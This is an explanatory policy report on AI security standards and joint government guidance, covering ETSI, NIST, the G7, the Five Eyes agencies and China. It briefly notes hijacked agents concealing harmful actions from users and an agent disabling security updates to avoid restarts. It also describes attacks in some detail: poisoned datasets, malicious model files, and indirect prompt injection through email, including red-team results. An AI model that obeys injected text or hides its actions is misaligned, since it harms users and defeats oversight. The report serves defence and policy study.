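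The result also applies only to the model that the shop tested. If the AI company replaces the model behind the API, the shop has to test again, and for that it needs advance notice or continued access to the old version. ETSI requires the small shop to test ("shall") but only recommends ("should") that Developers, here the much larger AI company, offer the previews and fixed versions that retesting depends on.

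Under the third provision, a Developer that cannot resolve a threat must tell the System Operator, who must tell the users. Prompt injection is one such threat. The shop could put a notice beside the chat window warning that text written by other people may mislead the assistant, that the assistant never asks for card details, and that customers should check deliveries on the order page. The notice is easy to add, but many customers will not read it, so the limit on permissions protects them better.

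### How an assessor could test compliance

An assessor can inspect the shop's list of permissions, its test results and its notice. Hall described the requirements as "clear, testable" in *Working towards a European baseline for secure AI*, a post for DSIT. Some of them are, such as the duty to publish a policy for reporting vulnerabilities, which an outsider can check in minutes.

The requirement that AI systems be designed "to withstand adversarial AI attacks" is hard to assess consistently. Even the most robust image classifier in Bunzel's comparison got about a quarter of altered pictures wrong on an easy test. An assessor who applied the requirement literally would fail every such system, while a lenient one would pass any firm that had tried some defence. ETSI sets no pass mark. It also lets operators take cost and their own risk tolerance into account, and asks only for "proportionate"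 protection of confidential model weights. A developer that can stop only amateurs and one that can also stop crime syndicates could therefore both claim to comply.

ETSI's guide does not explain how to verify conformity, and under it "regularly" can mean anything from continuously to once a year, depending on the risk. The companion specification on assessment, TS 104 216, was still in development in January 2026, according to WiredGov. Two assessors could therefore disagree about whether the same chatbot conforms.

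When ETSI (2026) announced the standard, the chair of its AI security committee, Scott Cadzow, said organisations could have "full confidence" in AI systems that are secure by design. But ETSI states in the standard that "a higher level of risk will remain" in AI systems even after an organisation has applied controls.

### Approval and national adoption

ETSI can publish a technical specification once the responsible committee has approved it, but a European Standard also needs the agreement of national standards organisations. As ETSI's *Standards making process* explains, at least four members must propose the work. After the committee approves a draft, each national organisation consults the public in its country and casts a weighted vote. The draft passes if at least 71% of the weighted votes are in favour. The consultation and vote on EN 304 223 ran from 8 September to 8 December 2025.

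Although Britain had left the EU, it took part through the British Standards Institution. If the EU had requested the standard, Britain would have had no vote on its final approval, because ETSI reserves that decision in such cases for the national bodies of EU member states. The ordinary procedure therefore suited the British government, which wanted its own code to become a European standard.

A national organisation can adopt the standard by publishing the identical text, issuing a sheet that endorses it or announcing it in an official journal, according to ETSI's *Transposition and Withdrawal*. Estonia's version took effect on 31 December 2025, and Slovenia published its version a week later. Adoption means that a developer does not have to compare some 30 national standards on the same subject. It does not oblige companies to follow the standard, since the EU's regulation on standardisation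 treats standards as specifications with which "compliance is not compulsory" (European Union, 2024).

Public buyers may give the text more force than national adoption does. Hall expects organisations to cite it in procurement and supplier requirements and use it as evidence in audits. In Ireland, an appendix to NCSC-IE's *Secure AI Adoption* (2026), which is guidance for public bodies, maps ETSI's work to CyFun, a general cybersecurity framework.

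### Why it is not a harmonised standard

EN 304 223 is not a harmonised standard under the EU AI Act, so a company that follows it is not presumed to meet the Act's security duty. A harmonised standard starts with a request from the European Commission. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write standards for the Act on ten subjects, including cybersecurity, according to its *General FAQ*. EN 304 223 instead came from ETSI's members, through the procedure for their proposals. Even a standard that the Commission requested is often cited in the Official Journal only months or years after publication, according to Adam Leon Smith's *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance*.

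Aligning EN 304 223 with the EU AI Act is useful but does not give the standard legal recognition, although ETSI's *A world first* (2026) may suggest otherwise by promising "alignment with European legislation, including the EU AI Act". A company can present compliance with EN 304 223 as evidence that its system is secure, but must itself show how each requirement relates to the Act. If it follows a cited standard instead, the authorities have to prove that it does not comply with the Act.

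The text intended for that role is prEN 18282, published in draft as CEN-CENELEC's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems*. It covers AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which include software that scores people's creditworthiness. Its core is a list of attacks, such as data poisoning and evasion, with measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each. Unlike EN 304 223, it also has clauses on how much knowledge testers should assume an attacker has and on the criteria for passing a test. It leaves out conventional cybersecurity, so its users still need something like EN 304 223 for access rights and backups. It also lets a provider replace a technique that is not reasonably attainable if the provider justifies the alternative in writing.

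The draft cybersecurity standard is late. In October 2025, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced exceptional measures to have the standards for the AI Act available by the last quarter of 2026. The cybersecurity draft went out for comment in May 2026, and DIN's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026) gives 15 July as the end of Germany's consultation. The draft's catalogue entry gives a publication date of 12 January 2027, after which the Commission must review the text before it can cite it.

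### The precedent of connected devices

The British government had already taken one voluntary code through ETSI and into law. In October 2018 it published the code, a set of 13 guidelines for makers of internet-connected consumer products, such as cameras, toys and door locks. ETSI turned the code into a technical specification in February 2019 and a European Standard, EN 303 645, in June 2020. Parliament passed the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act in 2022, and its security duties took effect on 29 April 2024. A company that breaks them risks a penalty of up to £10 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

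The duties correspond to only the first three of the 13 guidelines. Manufacturers may not ship devices with a shared or easily guessed default password. They must publish a way to report security flaws and say how long they will provide security updates. Meeting the matching provisions of EN 303 645 also counts as compliance with the law, so companies that had adopted the standard early had little left to do.

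These three duties were easy to put into law because an inspector can check them by buying a device and reading the maker's website. Parliament could also impose duties on importers and shops when the maker is abroad. The harm was already visible in 2016, when malware called Mirai took over hundreds of thousands of devices by trying a short list of factory passwords, then used them to knock major websites offline. Ministers warned in 2018 that they would consider legislation if the industry did not act, but few makers did. In 2021, only about a fifth of the makers surveyed by the IoT Security Foundation, an industry group, had a public way to report flaws.

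The AI code became a European Standard in less than 11 months, compared with 20 for the device code. But the government has made no comparable threat to turn the AI code into law. In its 2025 response, it acknowledged calls for compulsory requirements but chose to concentrate on the standard. The binding rules it promised at the time would cover only the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, not the shop or most other users of the code. The device code led to enforceable duties after five and a half years. At that pace, the AI code would do so in mid-2030.

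A law could adopt parts of the AI standard in the same way. An inspector can check whether a developer has published a reporting policy, released cryptographic hashes for its model files and recorded where public training data came from. Resistance to prompt injection is harder to check because there is no single fault, such as a default password, that a maker can remove and an inspector can find. A British AI law modelled on the device law would therefore probably cover disclosure and record-keeping well but do less to address the attacks most distinctive to AI.

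### American, international and Singaporean texts

Other bodies were working on the same problem. NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile, from December 2025, applies its general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The framework lists outcomes, such as having an inventory of software, under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. The profile explains what each outcome means for AI and proposes a priority for it. It has a wider scope than ETSI's standard because it includes AI-enabled attacks.

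NIST's control overlays are more specific. Each overlay selects the controls that matter for one kind of system and adapts them. The controls come from Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of more than a thousand security controls and enhancements that US federal agencies use to protect their systems. In August 2025 NIST proposed five overlays, for generative AI, predictive AI, single AI agents, groups of agents and AI developers. The shop would need only the generative AI overlay, whereas it has to work out for itself which of ETSI's 72 provisions apply.

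ISO/IEC 27090, which was still a draft in May 2026, gives guidance on security threats to AI systems. A company cannot be certified for following it, but its vocabulary may influence certifiable standards. CEN-CENELEC adapted ISO/IEC 27090's definitions of data poisoning and model theft for the European draft.

Singapore's Cyber Security Agency published voluntary guidelines in October 2024, three months before the final British code. They also cover a system in five stages, from planning to end of life, and begin with a risk assessment. A companion guide collects practical measures from industry and researchers, and the agency can update it without changing the guidelines.

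| Text | Form | When a company would need it |
|---|---|---|
| EN 304 223 | Requirements and recommendations by phase and role | A customer's contract or tender asks for it |
| prEN 18282 | Measures and tests by type of attack | It sells a high-risk AI system in the EU and wants the presumption, once the Commission cites the standard |
| NIST's Cyber AI Profile | Outcomes with priorities | A customer organises its security by NIST's framework |
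| NIST's control overlays | Selected and adapted controls | It supplies a US federal agency that applies them |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Guidance on threats and responses | It wants a common vocabulary for its own risk assessment |
| Singapore's guidelines | Advice by stage | A customer or regulator in Singapore refers to them |

The texts contain most of the same measures. Under all of them, a company should assess threats specific to AI, check outside components, limit access and monitor the system in use. ETSI has matched its requirements with NIST's profile and Singapore's guidelines so that companies can see where they overlap. For example, the shop's restricted order program satisfies ETSI's provision on permissions and also applies "least privilege", a long-standing control in NIST's catalogue.

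A company that sells credit-scoring software to a British bank, a French lender and a US federal agency could still face three sets of demands. The bank might require EN 304 223 by contract. For the sale to the French lender, the software would count as high-risk under EU law, which requires tests and technical documentation. The agency would want the security controls identified by their numbers in NIST's catalogue. The company could reuse its threat assessment and many of its test results, but would have to present them in three forms, because meeting one set of requirements is not enough to satisfy another.

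## 2024 to 2026: joint guidance on deployment, supply chains and agents

While ETSI was turning general advice into requirements, the cybersecurity agencies wrote joint guidance for particular situations, such as installing someone else's model or letting an AI agent read email. They worked in smaller groups than the 18-country group of 2023, and membership varied by subject.

### Installing a model and protecting its data

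In April 2024, the NSA, CISA and the FBI published *Deploying AI Systems Securely* with the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It advises organisations that run someone else's AI system on their own machines or in a private cloud. The advice applies to a bank that downloads a model and runs it itself, but not to one that only uses a developer's online service.

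The agencies tell such a bank to check a new model before running it on its ordinary network. Staff should confirm where the files came from, then examine them in a separate zone and scan them for malicious code. The developer should supply a threat model for the system. Once the model is in use, the bank should encrypt the weights and keep the keys in a hardware security module, a device built to hold keys securely. Access to the weights should require two people. The bank should also archive each version so that it can return to the last good one after an attack, and test every new version fully before using it. This advice is more specific than the 2023 Guidelines, but the agencies still set no test that a model must pass.

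The NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) followed in May, with the same signatories except Canada. Its ten practices include using authoritative sources, recording where data came from, encrypting it and deleting it securely. Whoever creates a dataset should sign it digitally, and anyone who changes it later should sign the new version. The agencies also say that a system's output should generally have the same classification as its input. If the bank's assistant reads confidential customer files, the bank should treat its answers as confidential too.

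Two pieces of advice on data poisoning offer less protection than they seem to. The agencies suggest adding clean data to "outnumber" the poisoned examples, if there are few of them. Five months later, experiments by Souly and colleagues showed that this dilution hardly helps. The agencies also say that a sudden change in a model's performance points to an attack, while a slow one more likely means that the incoming data has changed. That may help detect crude poisoning, but a backdoor doesn't affect performance until someone uses the trigger.

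### How tampered components reach a user

Most organisations get their models, data and software libraries from third parties. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC, 2026) worked with agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States to expand an earlier guide to these supply chains. NCSC-NZ released it in New Zealand on 6 March as *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026).

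A model file can carry malicious code because some formats store instructions for rebuilding the model along with its weights, and the computer runs these instructions when someone loads the file. An attacker can take a popular open-weight model, add commands and upload the result to a sharing site. The engineer who downloads it gets a model that answers questions normally while the added commands run in the background. According to NCSC-NZ, research in 2025 showed that such files were still getting past the security checks on popular platforms.

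Formats that store only weights prevent this, and the agencies say such formats rarely have significant drawbacks. However, they don't protect against a backdoor in the weights themselves. Attackers can also split malware into pieces and hide them among the weights, where antivirus programs may not scan. Removing or adjusting some of the weights can break up the pieces, but often makes the model perform worse.

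Attackers can also tamper with a dataset after it has been compiled. A large image dataset is often just a list of web addresses, and users download the pictures themselves, sometimes years later. By then some of the domain names have expired, and an attacker can buy them and put up other pictures. This is called split-view poisoning, because the person who compiled the list saw one version and the user receives another. The NSA and its partners say that about $1,000 often buys control of enough of a dataset to poison it effectively, and that in some cases $60 is enough.

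Wikipedia has a related weakness because it publishes copies of its text twice a month at predictable times. An attacker can edit a page just before it is copied, and the copy keeps the false text even if a volunteer corrects the page minutes later. Carlini and colleagues used this method as the basis for their estimate of how much of Wikipedia an attacker could manipulate. The agencies suggest copying pages in random order, or freezing edits until someone has reviewed them.

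An attacker can also publish a harmful software library under a name similar to a well-known one, so that programmers who mistype the name install the wrong library. Attackers can compromise the real library too. NCSC-NZ reports that in 2024, people who installed a published AI library unknowingly installed malware that used their computers to mine cryptocurrency.

### What hashes, signatures and provenance records can show

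A hash shows whether a model file has changed since the developer computed the hash, but not whether someone had tampered with the file before then. An attacker who controls the developer's website can also replace the file and the hash together.

Hashes work well against split-view poisoning. The compiler of an image list can record a hash for each picture, and users can discard any picture that no longer matches, though they will also lose harmless pictures that their owners have resized. Text collected straight from the web usually has no trusted original to compare with. The agencies suggest accepting some material only if it appears on many separate sites, which forces an attacker to control many of them.

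A digital signature adds evidence of who approved a file. The developer signs with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with a matching public key. An attacker who replaces the file on the website cannot produce a valid signature without the secret key. But a signed file can still be harmful. In the SolarWinds attack, the intruders inserted their code before the company signed the update, so customers received malware with a genuine signature.

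Provenance records list where data came from and who changed it. If a source later turns out to be poisoned, the developer can use the records to find every model trained on it. But a record may correctly state which site a page came from and when, even though the text was false from the start.

None of these checks can show the bank whether a developer trained its model on poisoned data. The NSA and its partners therefore advise buyers to consider asking for a formal certificate that the supplier's systems are free of "known compromised data". A supplier that has never looked for poisoned data could honestly sign this. The agencies acknowledge that nobody can yet prescribe a precise method for filtering data on the scale of the web, and they advise organisations not to use web data if they cannot check it properly. The bank can follow that advice when it trains its own payment filter, but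 it can hardly do so when it uses a large language model, because developers train these models on text from the web.

### The G7's list of ingredients

An SBOM for AI is a machine-readable list of an AI system's components, including its models and datasets. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, which is separate from the G7's group for banks, published a shared vision for such lists in June 2025, explaining their purpose and outlining what they should contain. Experts led by the Italian and German agencies worked out the details between August 2025 and February 2026. The seven countries' agencies published the resulting minimum elements on 12 May 2026, in collaboration with the European Commission.

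There are 50 elements in seven groups, which the G7 calls clusters. As an invented example, suppose the small retailer from ETSI's guide stops renting a model for its chatbot and adapts an open-weight one instead. Part of its list might read as follows:

| Cluster | Elements | What the shop might enter |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata, about the list itself | 10 | Written by the shop; version 1.0; 3 June 2026; digitally signed |
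| System level properties | 9 | Order assistant 2.1; contains a language model, an order lookup program and a product database |
| Models | 13 | Open-weight model, version 3.1; 8 billion parameters; hash of the weights file; adapted by the shop |
| Datasets | 10 | 4,000 customer chats from the shop's own records; used for fine-tuning; contain personal data |
| Infrastructure | 2 | Version 0.9 of the library that runs the model; link to a list of hardware |
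| Security properties | 4 | Filter for prompt injection; read-only access to orders; link to known flaws |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Success rate in attack tests; share of time the service is available |

The list is most useful when someone finds a fault. If researchers report a flaw in version 0.9 of the library, the shop can see that it is affected. If the maker of the original model announces that an attacker replaced its download file for a week, the shop can compare hashes to check its own copy. The group warns that a list does not protect a supply chain by itself, and that organisations have to connect it to tools such as vulnerability scanners. Even then, it cannot reveal a backdoor that nobody has discovered.

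A shop that rents its model will find the list harder to complete. It never sees the weights file, so under the G7's instructions it enters the hash as unknown. It also depends on the developer for information about the training data. The agencies call the elements "not mandatory" and say they create no requirements, standards or legislation, so a developer that refuses to supply them breaks no rule. The March guide on supply chains advises organisations to "require and maintain" such a list, but whether a customer can get one by contract again depends on its bargaining power.

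The group also considered recording how much an AI system can decide by itself. It recognised that this would help buyers judge how much damage an attack could do, especially on agents, but chose not to make it a separate element because countries may handle autonomy differently, including through safety requirements. Without that element, a chatbot that only looks up orders and one that can also issue refunds could have very similar lists, though the second could do far more harm if hijacked.

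### How a hostile email takes over an assistant

Suppose a bank employee uses an AI assistant to sort her email. If she types something that makes the model ignore the bank's instructions, that is a direct prompt injection. In an indirect prompt injection, the instruction comes from someone without access to the assistant. For example, a stranger emails her an apparent advertisement containing text meant for the assistant. When she asks for a summary of urgent messages, the assistant adds the contents of her inbox to its prompt. The model treats the stranger's text as an instruction, carries it out with the tools it already has, and then writes her an ordinary-looking summary.

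Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, tested a scenario in which an attacker tries to make an assistant mark a message about an important contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary, so that the user misses the deadline. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026) gives the example of a phishing email that gets an email-monitoring agent to download malware.

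Web developers once had a similar problem with databases. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a form that asks for, say, a name, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this completely by sending the command and the customer's entry separately, so that the database never treats the entry as a command. A language model has no equivalent. It calculates

p(next token | operator's instructions, user's request, email),

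and receives all three parts as one sequence of tokens. Developers can put markers around the email and train the model not to obey anything between them. This makes attacks harder, but what the model learns is a tendency that may fail on unfamiliar wording. The software does not enforce it as a rule. Blocking known phrases does not help much either, because an attacker can always rephrase. Nor can the assistant simply ignore what emails ask for, since the employee may want it to enter a proposed meeting in her calendar.

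In December 2025, the NCSC's David C argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection. He calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using rights the attacker lacks. He therefore recommends limits enforced by ordinary software. While a model is processing text from an outsider, it should have no more rights than the outsider. For example, while reading a stranger's message, a bank's AI assistant could not open customer files or send email.

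Google and ETH Zurich researchers have proposed a more elaborate design. One model receives only the employee's request and plans the steps. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and can only return information such as a date. Ordinary software carries out the plan and checks where each piece of information may go. A hostile email can still supply a false date, but it can't add a bank transfer to the plan.

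### What the red-teaming competitions found

Dziemian and colleagues ran a three-week public competition with $40,000 in prizes, in cooperation with AI developers and the British and US government institutes. The 464 participants attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios, in which an agent called software tools, worked on code or operated a computer through its screen. Each participant could write one part of the material the agent would read, such as an email or a product review. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took a specified harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it.

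Of about 272,000 attempts, 8,648 succeeded, or 3.2%. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even against Opus 4.5, participants found a working attack in 13 of the 37 scenarios included in the final results. Model family affected robustness more than capability did, probably because of how developers train their models, and more capable models were not clearly more robust.

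The researchers then tried 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. Those that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models in 44% to 81% of cases. One template, which told the agent it was in a simulation, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes. An attacker can therefore develop an attack on one model and use it on another, which gives governments and developers a reason to share their findings. Dziemian and colleagues shared their full data with the British and US institutes. The organisers have repeated the competition several times in 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI developer Reflection.

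The researchers regard their rates as an upper bound on how often such an attack works in a single turn, because participants saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to cause, while real attackers usually know less. But these rates are averages that include first drafts and attempts by beginners, so a skilled attacker with a tested message could succeed more often.

*BrowseSafe++*, published in October 2026, shows that attacks on agents succeed far more often when the attacker can revise them. The researchers tested seven agents on 1,024 tasks. They began with a fixed hostile text, then revised it in response to the agent's behaviour, for up to 64 attempts in all. The original texts worked on 0.49% to 4% of tasks. After the revisions, attacks succeeded on 31% of tasks against Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5 and 79% to 95% against the other five agents. Many of these attacks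 only changed the agent's answer. When the goal was to change something in an application, the rate fell to 8% for Sonnet 5 and 29% for GPT-5.5. A developer that tests its agent only with a fixed collection of known attacks will therefore greatly underestimate the danger.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

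1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attack independently has a 1% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 9.6% after ten attempts, 63% after 100 and 95% after 300. An agent that resists 99% of attacks will therefore probably fail at least once against someone who can send it 100 malicious emails.

But real attempts are not independent, so the formula's estimate can be too high or too low. The measured results below come from *BrowseSafe++*, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and VentureBeat's report on tests of Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026.

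| Agent | Success at first attempt | Attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 64 | 73% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 64 | 27% | 65.2% |

The Claude models did better than the formula predicts, probably because they resist some kinds of attack every time. If 99 attempts have failed for the same reason, a hundredth adds little to the chance of success. GPT-5.5 did much worse than predicted, because the attackers learned from their failures and improved their later attempts. The success rate for single attempts is therefore a poor guide to how well an agent will resist a persistent attacker.

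An attacker who does not care which victims are compromised can send the same message to many assistants. If it works on 1% of assistants and the attacker sends it to 10,000, about 100 will obey on average, whether or not the outcomes are independent. *AgentCanary* (2026), another evaluation of agents, likewise concluded that the main danger of indirect injection lies more in persistence and scale than in the success of a single attempt. David C advises organisations to watch for failed tool calls, since an attacker usually has to refine an attack. This helps only if the attacker refines it on the victim's system, because practising on their own account with the same model leaves no failures there.

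Defences have improved. In Anthropic's tests of an agent that uses a web browser, new safeguards reduced the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.5 from 8% to 1.4%. No attack worked on the later Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. By the calculation used for the shop's 50 tests, the rate for similar scenarios is reasonably certain to be below about 2.3%. In a broader test, 2% of attacks on Opus 5 succeeded within 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

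The risk also depends on what the agent is doing. All 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 failed when it was working on code in a restricted setting, but when it operated a screen, attackers succeeded within 200 attempts in 57% of cases, even with safeguards on. A low rate of successful attacks may be acceptable for an assistant that drafts summaries, but not for one that can make payments without any other control.

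### Five kinds of risk from agents

CISA (2026) and the other Five Eyes agencies released *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* on 1 May 2026. They divide the risks into five categories and give an invented example of each.

Privilege risks come from giving an agent too many rights. In the agencies' example, an organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts. An attacker who compromises a minor tool the agent uses can then change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action.

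Design and configuration risks come from how an organisation sets up the system. If the system checks permissions only when the agent starts, an attacker can keep using an approval that should have expired. Behaviour risks include prompt injection, but they can also arise without an attacker. For example, an agent told to keep a server running might switch off security updates to avoid restarts. By including such cases, the agencies extended the guidance beyond AI security into AI safety.

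Structural risks arise when agents depend on one another and on outside tools. One agent can accept another's invented answer as fact, and agents may use a malicious tool more than a legitimate one if its description is persuasive. Accountability risks arise when errors are hard to trace afterwards. For example, if several agents helped approve a wrong payment, the records may be too scattered to show which step caused the error.

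### Limiting what an agent can do

The agencies' main remedy is least privilege, which ETSI's standard also requires. A calendar assistant, for example, should have access only to its user's meetings. Each agent should have its own identity, its credentials should expire when the job is done, and the system should check permission for every action.

The agencies want a person to approve any action with serious consequences, such as resetting a system or deleting important records, before the agent takes it. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Someone should also review any request to delete logs before it is carried out, since an intruder might want to erase the evidence.

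Approval works only if the person can see what they are approving. Dziemian and colleagues showed that a hijacked agent can describe a harmful action as if it were harmless. The bank should therefore use ordinary software to display the payee and the amount, rather than rely on the agent's description. It also has to keep the number of requests manageable. If an agent asks for approval 300 times a day and each check takes 20 seconds, an employee spends 100 minutes a day on checks and will be tempted to approve requests without reading them.

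The agencies also advise organisations to make an agent's actions reversible. Organisations can keep earlier versions of data and of the agent, and can classify actions by how hard they are to undo. An email assistant could save drafts for the employee to send, and a payment agent could wait an hour before sending money. Reversibility helps much less against leaks, because nobody can take back a confidential file once an attacker has a copy.

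The most restrictive advice is to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", and to extend their permissions in stages as tests justify it. ASD's ACSC and its partners also suggest considering whether a simpler tool would do, or whether the task is needed at all. They do not define low risk. An assistant that summarises email reads strangers' messages alongside confidential ones, and if it can also send email, a stranger may be able to use it to steal the confidential ones. An organisation could easily misjudge this risk if it considers how harmless the task sounds and not what access the agent has.

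### Adoption ahead of the guidance

Many organisations had started using agents before this advice appeared. Dziemian and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which 88% of organisations used AI in at least one business function and 62% were experimenting with agents. An experiment may involve only one small team, so the 62% figure does not show how many organisations rely on agents or what access those agents have. But the agencies wrote that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence.

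David C fears a repeat of SQL injection. Developers built databases into many websites before they had learned to protect them. Attacks peaked around 2010, more than ten years after the problem was first described, and became rare only after a decade of breaches had led to safer defaults. Prompt injection got its name in 2022, and the agencies' guidance on agents followed almost four years later. SQL injection, unlike prompt injection, had a complete remedy that developers could adopt. Companies that give agents broad access now may later have to restrict systems their staff have come to depend on, which is harder than limiting access from the start.

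### The June 2026 statement

On 22 June 2026, the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies issued a joint statement, *The AI shift in cyber risk*, chiefly about AI-enabled attacks. They warned that AI was making attacks faster and more sophisticated and shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use. They expected frontier models to transform both attack and defence within months.

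They asked business leaders to take five steps: connect fewer systems to the outside, install security updates faster, deal with systems that no longer receive updates, restrict access and prepare for incidents. They acknowledged that these steps were not new. Organisations that do not use AI need them as much as those that do.

The June statement widens the subject of cooperation considerably. The 2023 Guidelines and most of the texts that followed told developers and users how to protect AI systems, while the June statement is about protecting other systems from attackers who use AI. The agencies now have to share information about attackers quickly as well as agree on good practice, and the statement stresses this sharing among the five countries. Securing AI systems still matters for this purpose, because criminals could use a stolen model with strong hacking abilities to attack targets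 anywhere.

Some of the new advice is hard to reconcile with the old. The leaders urged organisations to build AI tools into their security operations, seven weeks after the same agencies had advised using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A tool that only flags suspicious activity may satisfy both, but an agent that can isolate computers or change access rights does not, because it needs broad privileges and has to read material written by attackers. Faster updates may also conflict with the 2024 advice to test each new version of a model fully before using it. An organisation can patch ordinary software quickly and still test a new model fully, but the agencies did not explain how to handle an urgent update that changes both.

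## 2023 to 2026: cooperation with China and through the United Nations

China signed the Bletchley Declaration in early November 2023, but no Chinese agency joined the Guidelines that CISA and the NCSC released later that month. Signatories to the declaration agreed to little more than further discussion, whereas the Guidelines gave practical advice, mostly from allied agencies. Over the next three years, US allies agreed on increasingly detailed texts, while agreements that included China remained general.

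### Who signs what

The 28 countries at Bletchley included six from Africa, Latin America and South Asia. ASIS International's *U.S., UK Release Guidelines to Ensure Security Is Baked into Artificial Intelligence* lists only two countries from these regions, Nigeria and Chile, among those that endorsed the Guidelines. Neither joined the more specific texts that followed.

| Text | Date | Countries | From Africa, Latin America or South Asia |
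|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | 28 | Brazil, Chile, India, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda |
| Guidelines for secure AI system development | November 2023 | 18 | Chile, Nigeria |
| Deploying AI Systems Securely | April 2024 | 5 | None |
| AI Data Security | May 2025 | 4 | None |
| Guide to AI supply chains | March 2026 | 8 | None |
| Careful adoption of agentic AI services | May 2026 | 5 | None |
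| G7 list of components | May 2026 | 7 | None |

The agencies publish this advice openly, so a bank in Lagos or Dhaka can follow it just as a bank in London can. But a bank in Lagos or Dhaka may miss warnings about current attacks, which agencies often share privately with trusted partners. Nigeria, speaking for the African Group at a UN meeting on cybersecurity, stressed how severely attacks affect countries with limited resources, according to Digital Watch's *1st meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism*.

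Asia Times (2026) reported that China formed its own AI partnerships with 28 nations, mainly from the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026.

### China's framework and its standard for AI services

China published its own proposal, the Global AI Governance Initiative, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. It called for an international body under the United Nations, equal rights for all countries to develop AI, and an end to exclusive groups and to restrictions that disrupt the supply of technology. Chinese officials could therefore sign a declaration open to all regions more easily than a text written by US allies.

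China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, TC260, wrote an AI Safety Governance Framework to put the Initiative into practice, according to DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024). The title is hard to translate because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. A single Chinese document may therefore cover data poisoning, chatbots that give harmful answers and the loss of human control over AI, topics that Western governments usually divide among different agencies.

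The technical dangers listed in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* are similar to those in NIST's taxonomy. They include poisoned training data, altered inputs, backdoors and the theft of a model's parameters. Under "supply chain security", both TC260 and the Western agencies include tampering with components on their way to the user. TC260 also includes a risk absent from the Western guidance, that another country will stop delivering chips, software or tools, and it names export restrictions as a cause.

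TC260 published a second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, it gives detailed technical recommendations for each stage of a system's life. The 2023 Guidelines and ETSI's standard are also arranged by stage. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found growing concern in the new version about the abuse of open-source models and the loss of control over AI. The concern about open-source models is notable because Chinese companies publish the best open-weight models.

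The framework is advisory. A national standard for generative AI services, in effect since 1 November 2025, is more specific. It is also formally a recommendation, but Chinese law requires many public AI services to pass a security assessment, and regulators use the standard to judge them. This gives the standard a link to law that ETSI's lacks.

Most of its numerical requirements concern the content a model may generate. It lists 31 kinds of unacceptable content, from incitement against the state to discrimination and breaches of commercial secrets. A provider may not collect data from a source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful. Reviewers must read a random sample of at least 4,000 items of training data and find at least 96% acceptable.

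These checks offer almost no protection against a backdoor. Souly and colleagues needed about 250 poisoned documents, and a training set of 260 billion tokens holds about 155 million documents of the length they used. The chance that a random sample of 4,000 contains even one of the poisoned documents is about

4,000 · 250 / 155,000,000 ≈ 0.6%.

Even a reviewer who found a poisoned document might approve it, since it need not contain anything illegal. In a note to its translation of the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology doubts that regulators can enforce the stricter measures, given the "cutthroat competition" among Chinese developers and how quickly they replace their models.

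### The Chinese and Western measures compared

On ordinary computer security, the Chinese and Western texts ask for much the same.

| Subject | Western joint guidance and ETSI's standard | China's framework and standard |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned data | Record sources, compare hashes, examine data where possible | Inspect each source and a random sample |
| Hostile inputs | Test before release, restrict what the system can do | Monitor inputs for attacks |
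| Theft of the model | Encrypt weights, limit access, require two people to approve it | Recognise theft as a risk, protect the training environment |
| Outside components | Check signatures and hashes, keep a list of components | Audit open-source software, repair flaws, consider whether supplies are secure |
| Separation and recovery | Separate sensitive environments, keep offline backups | Separate training from the public service, keep backups |
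| Autonomous systems | Grant few permissions, have a person approve serious actions | Keep systems under human control |
| Content of answers | Mostly left to other rules | 31 categories, with tests and pass marks |

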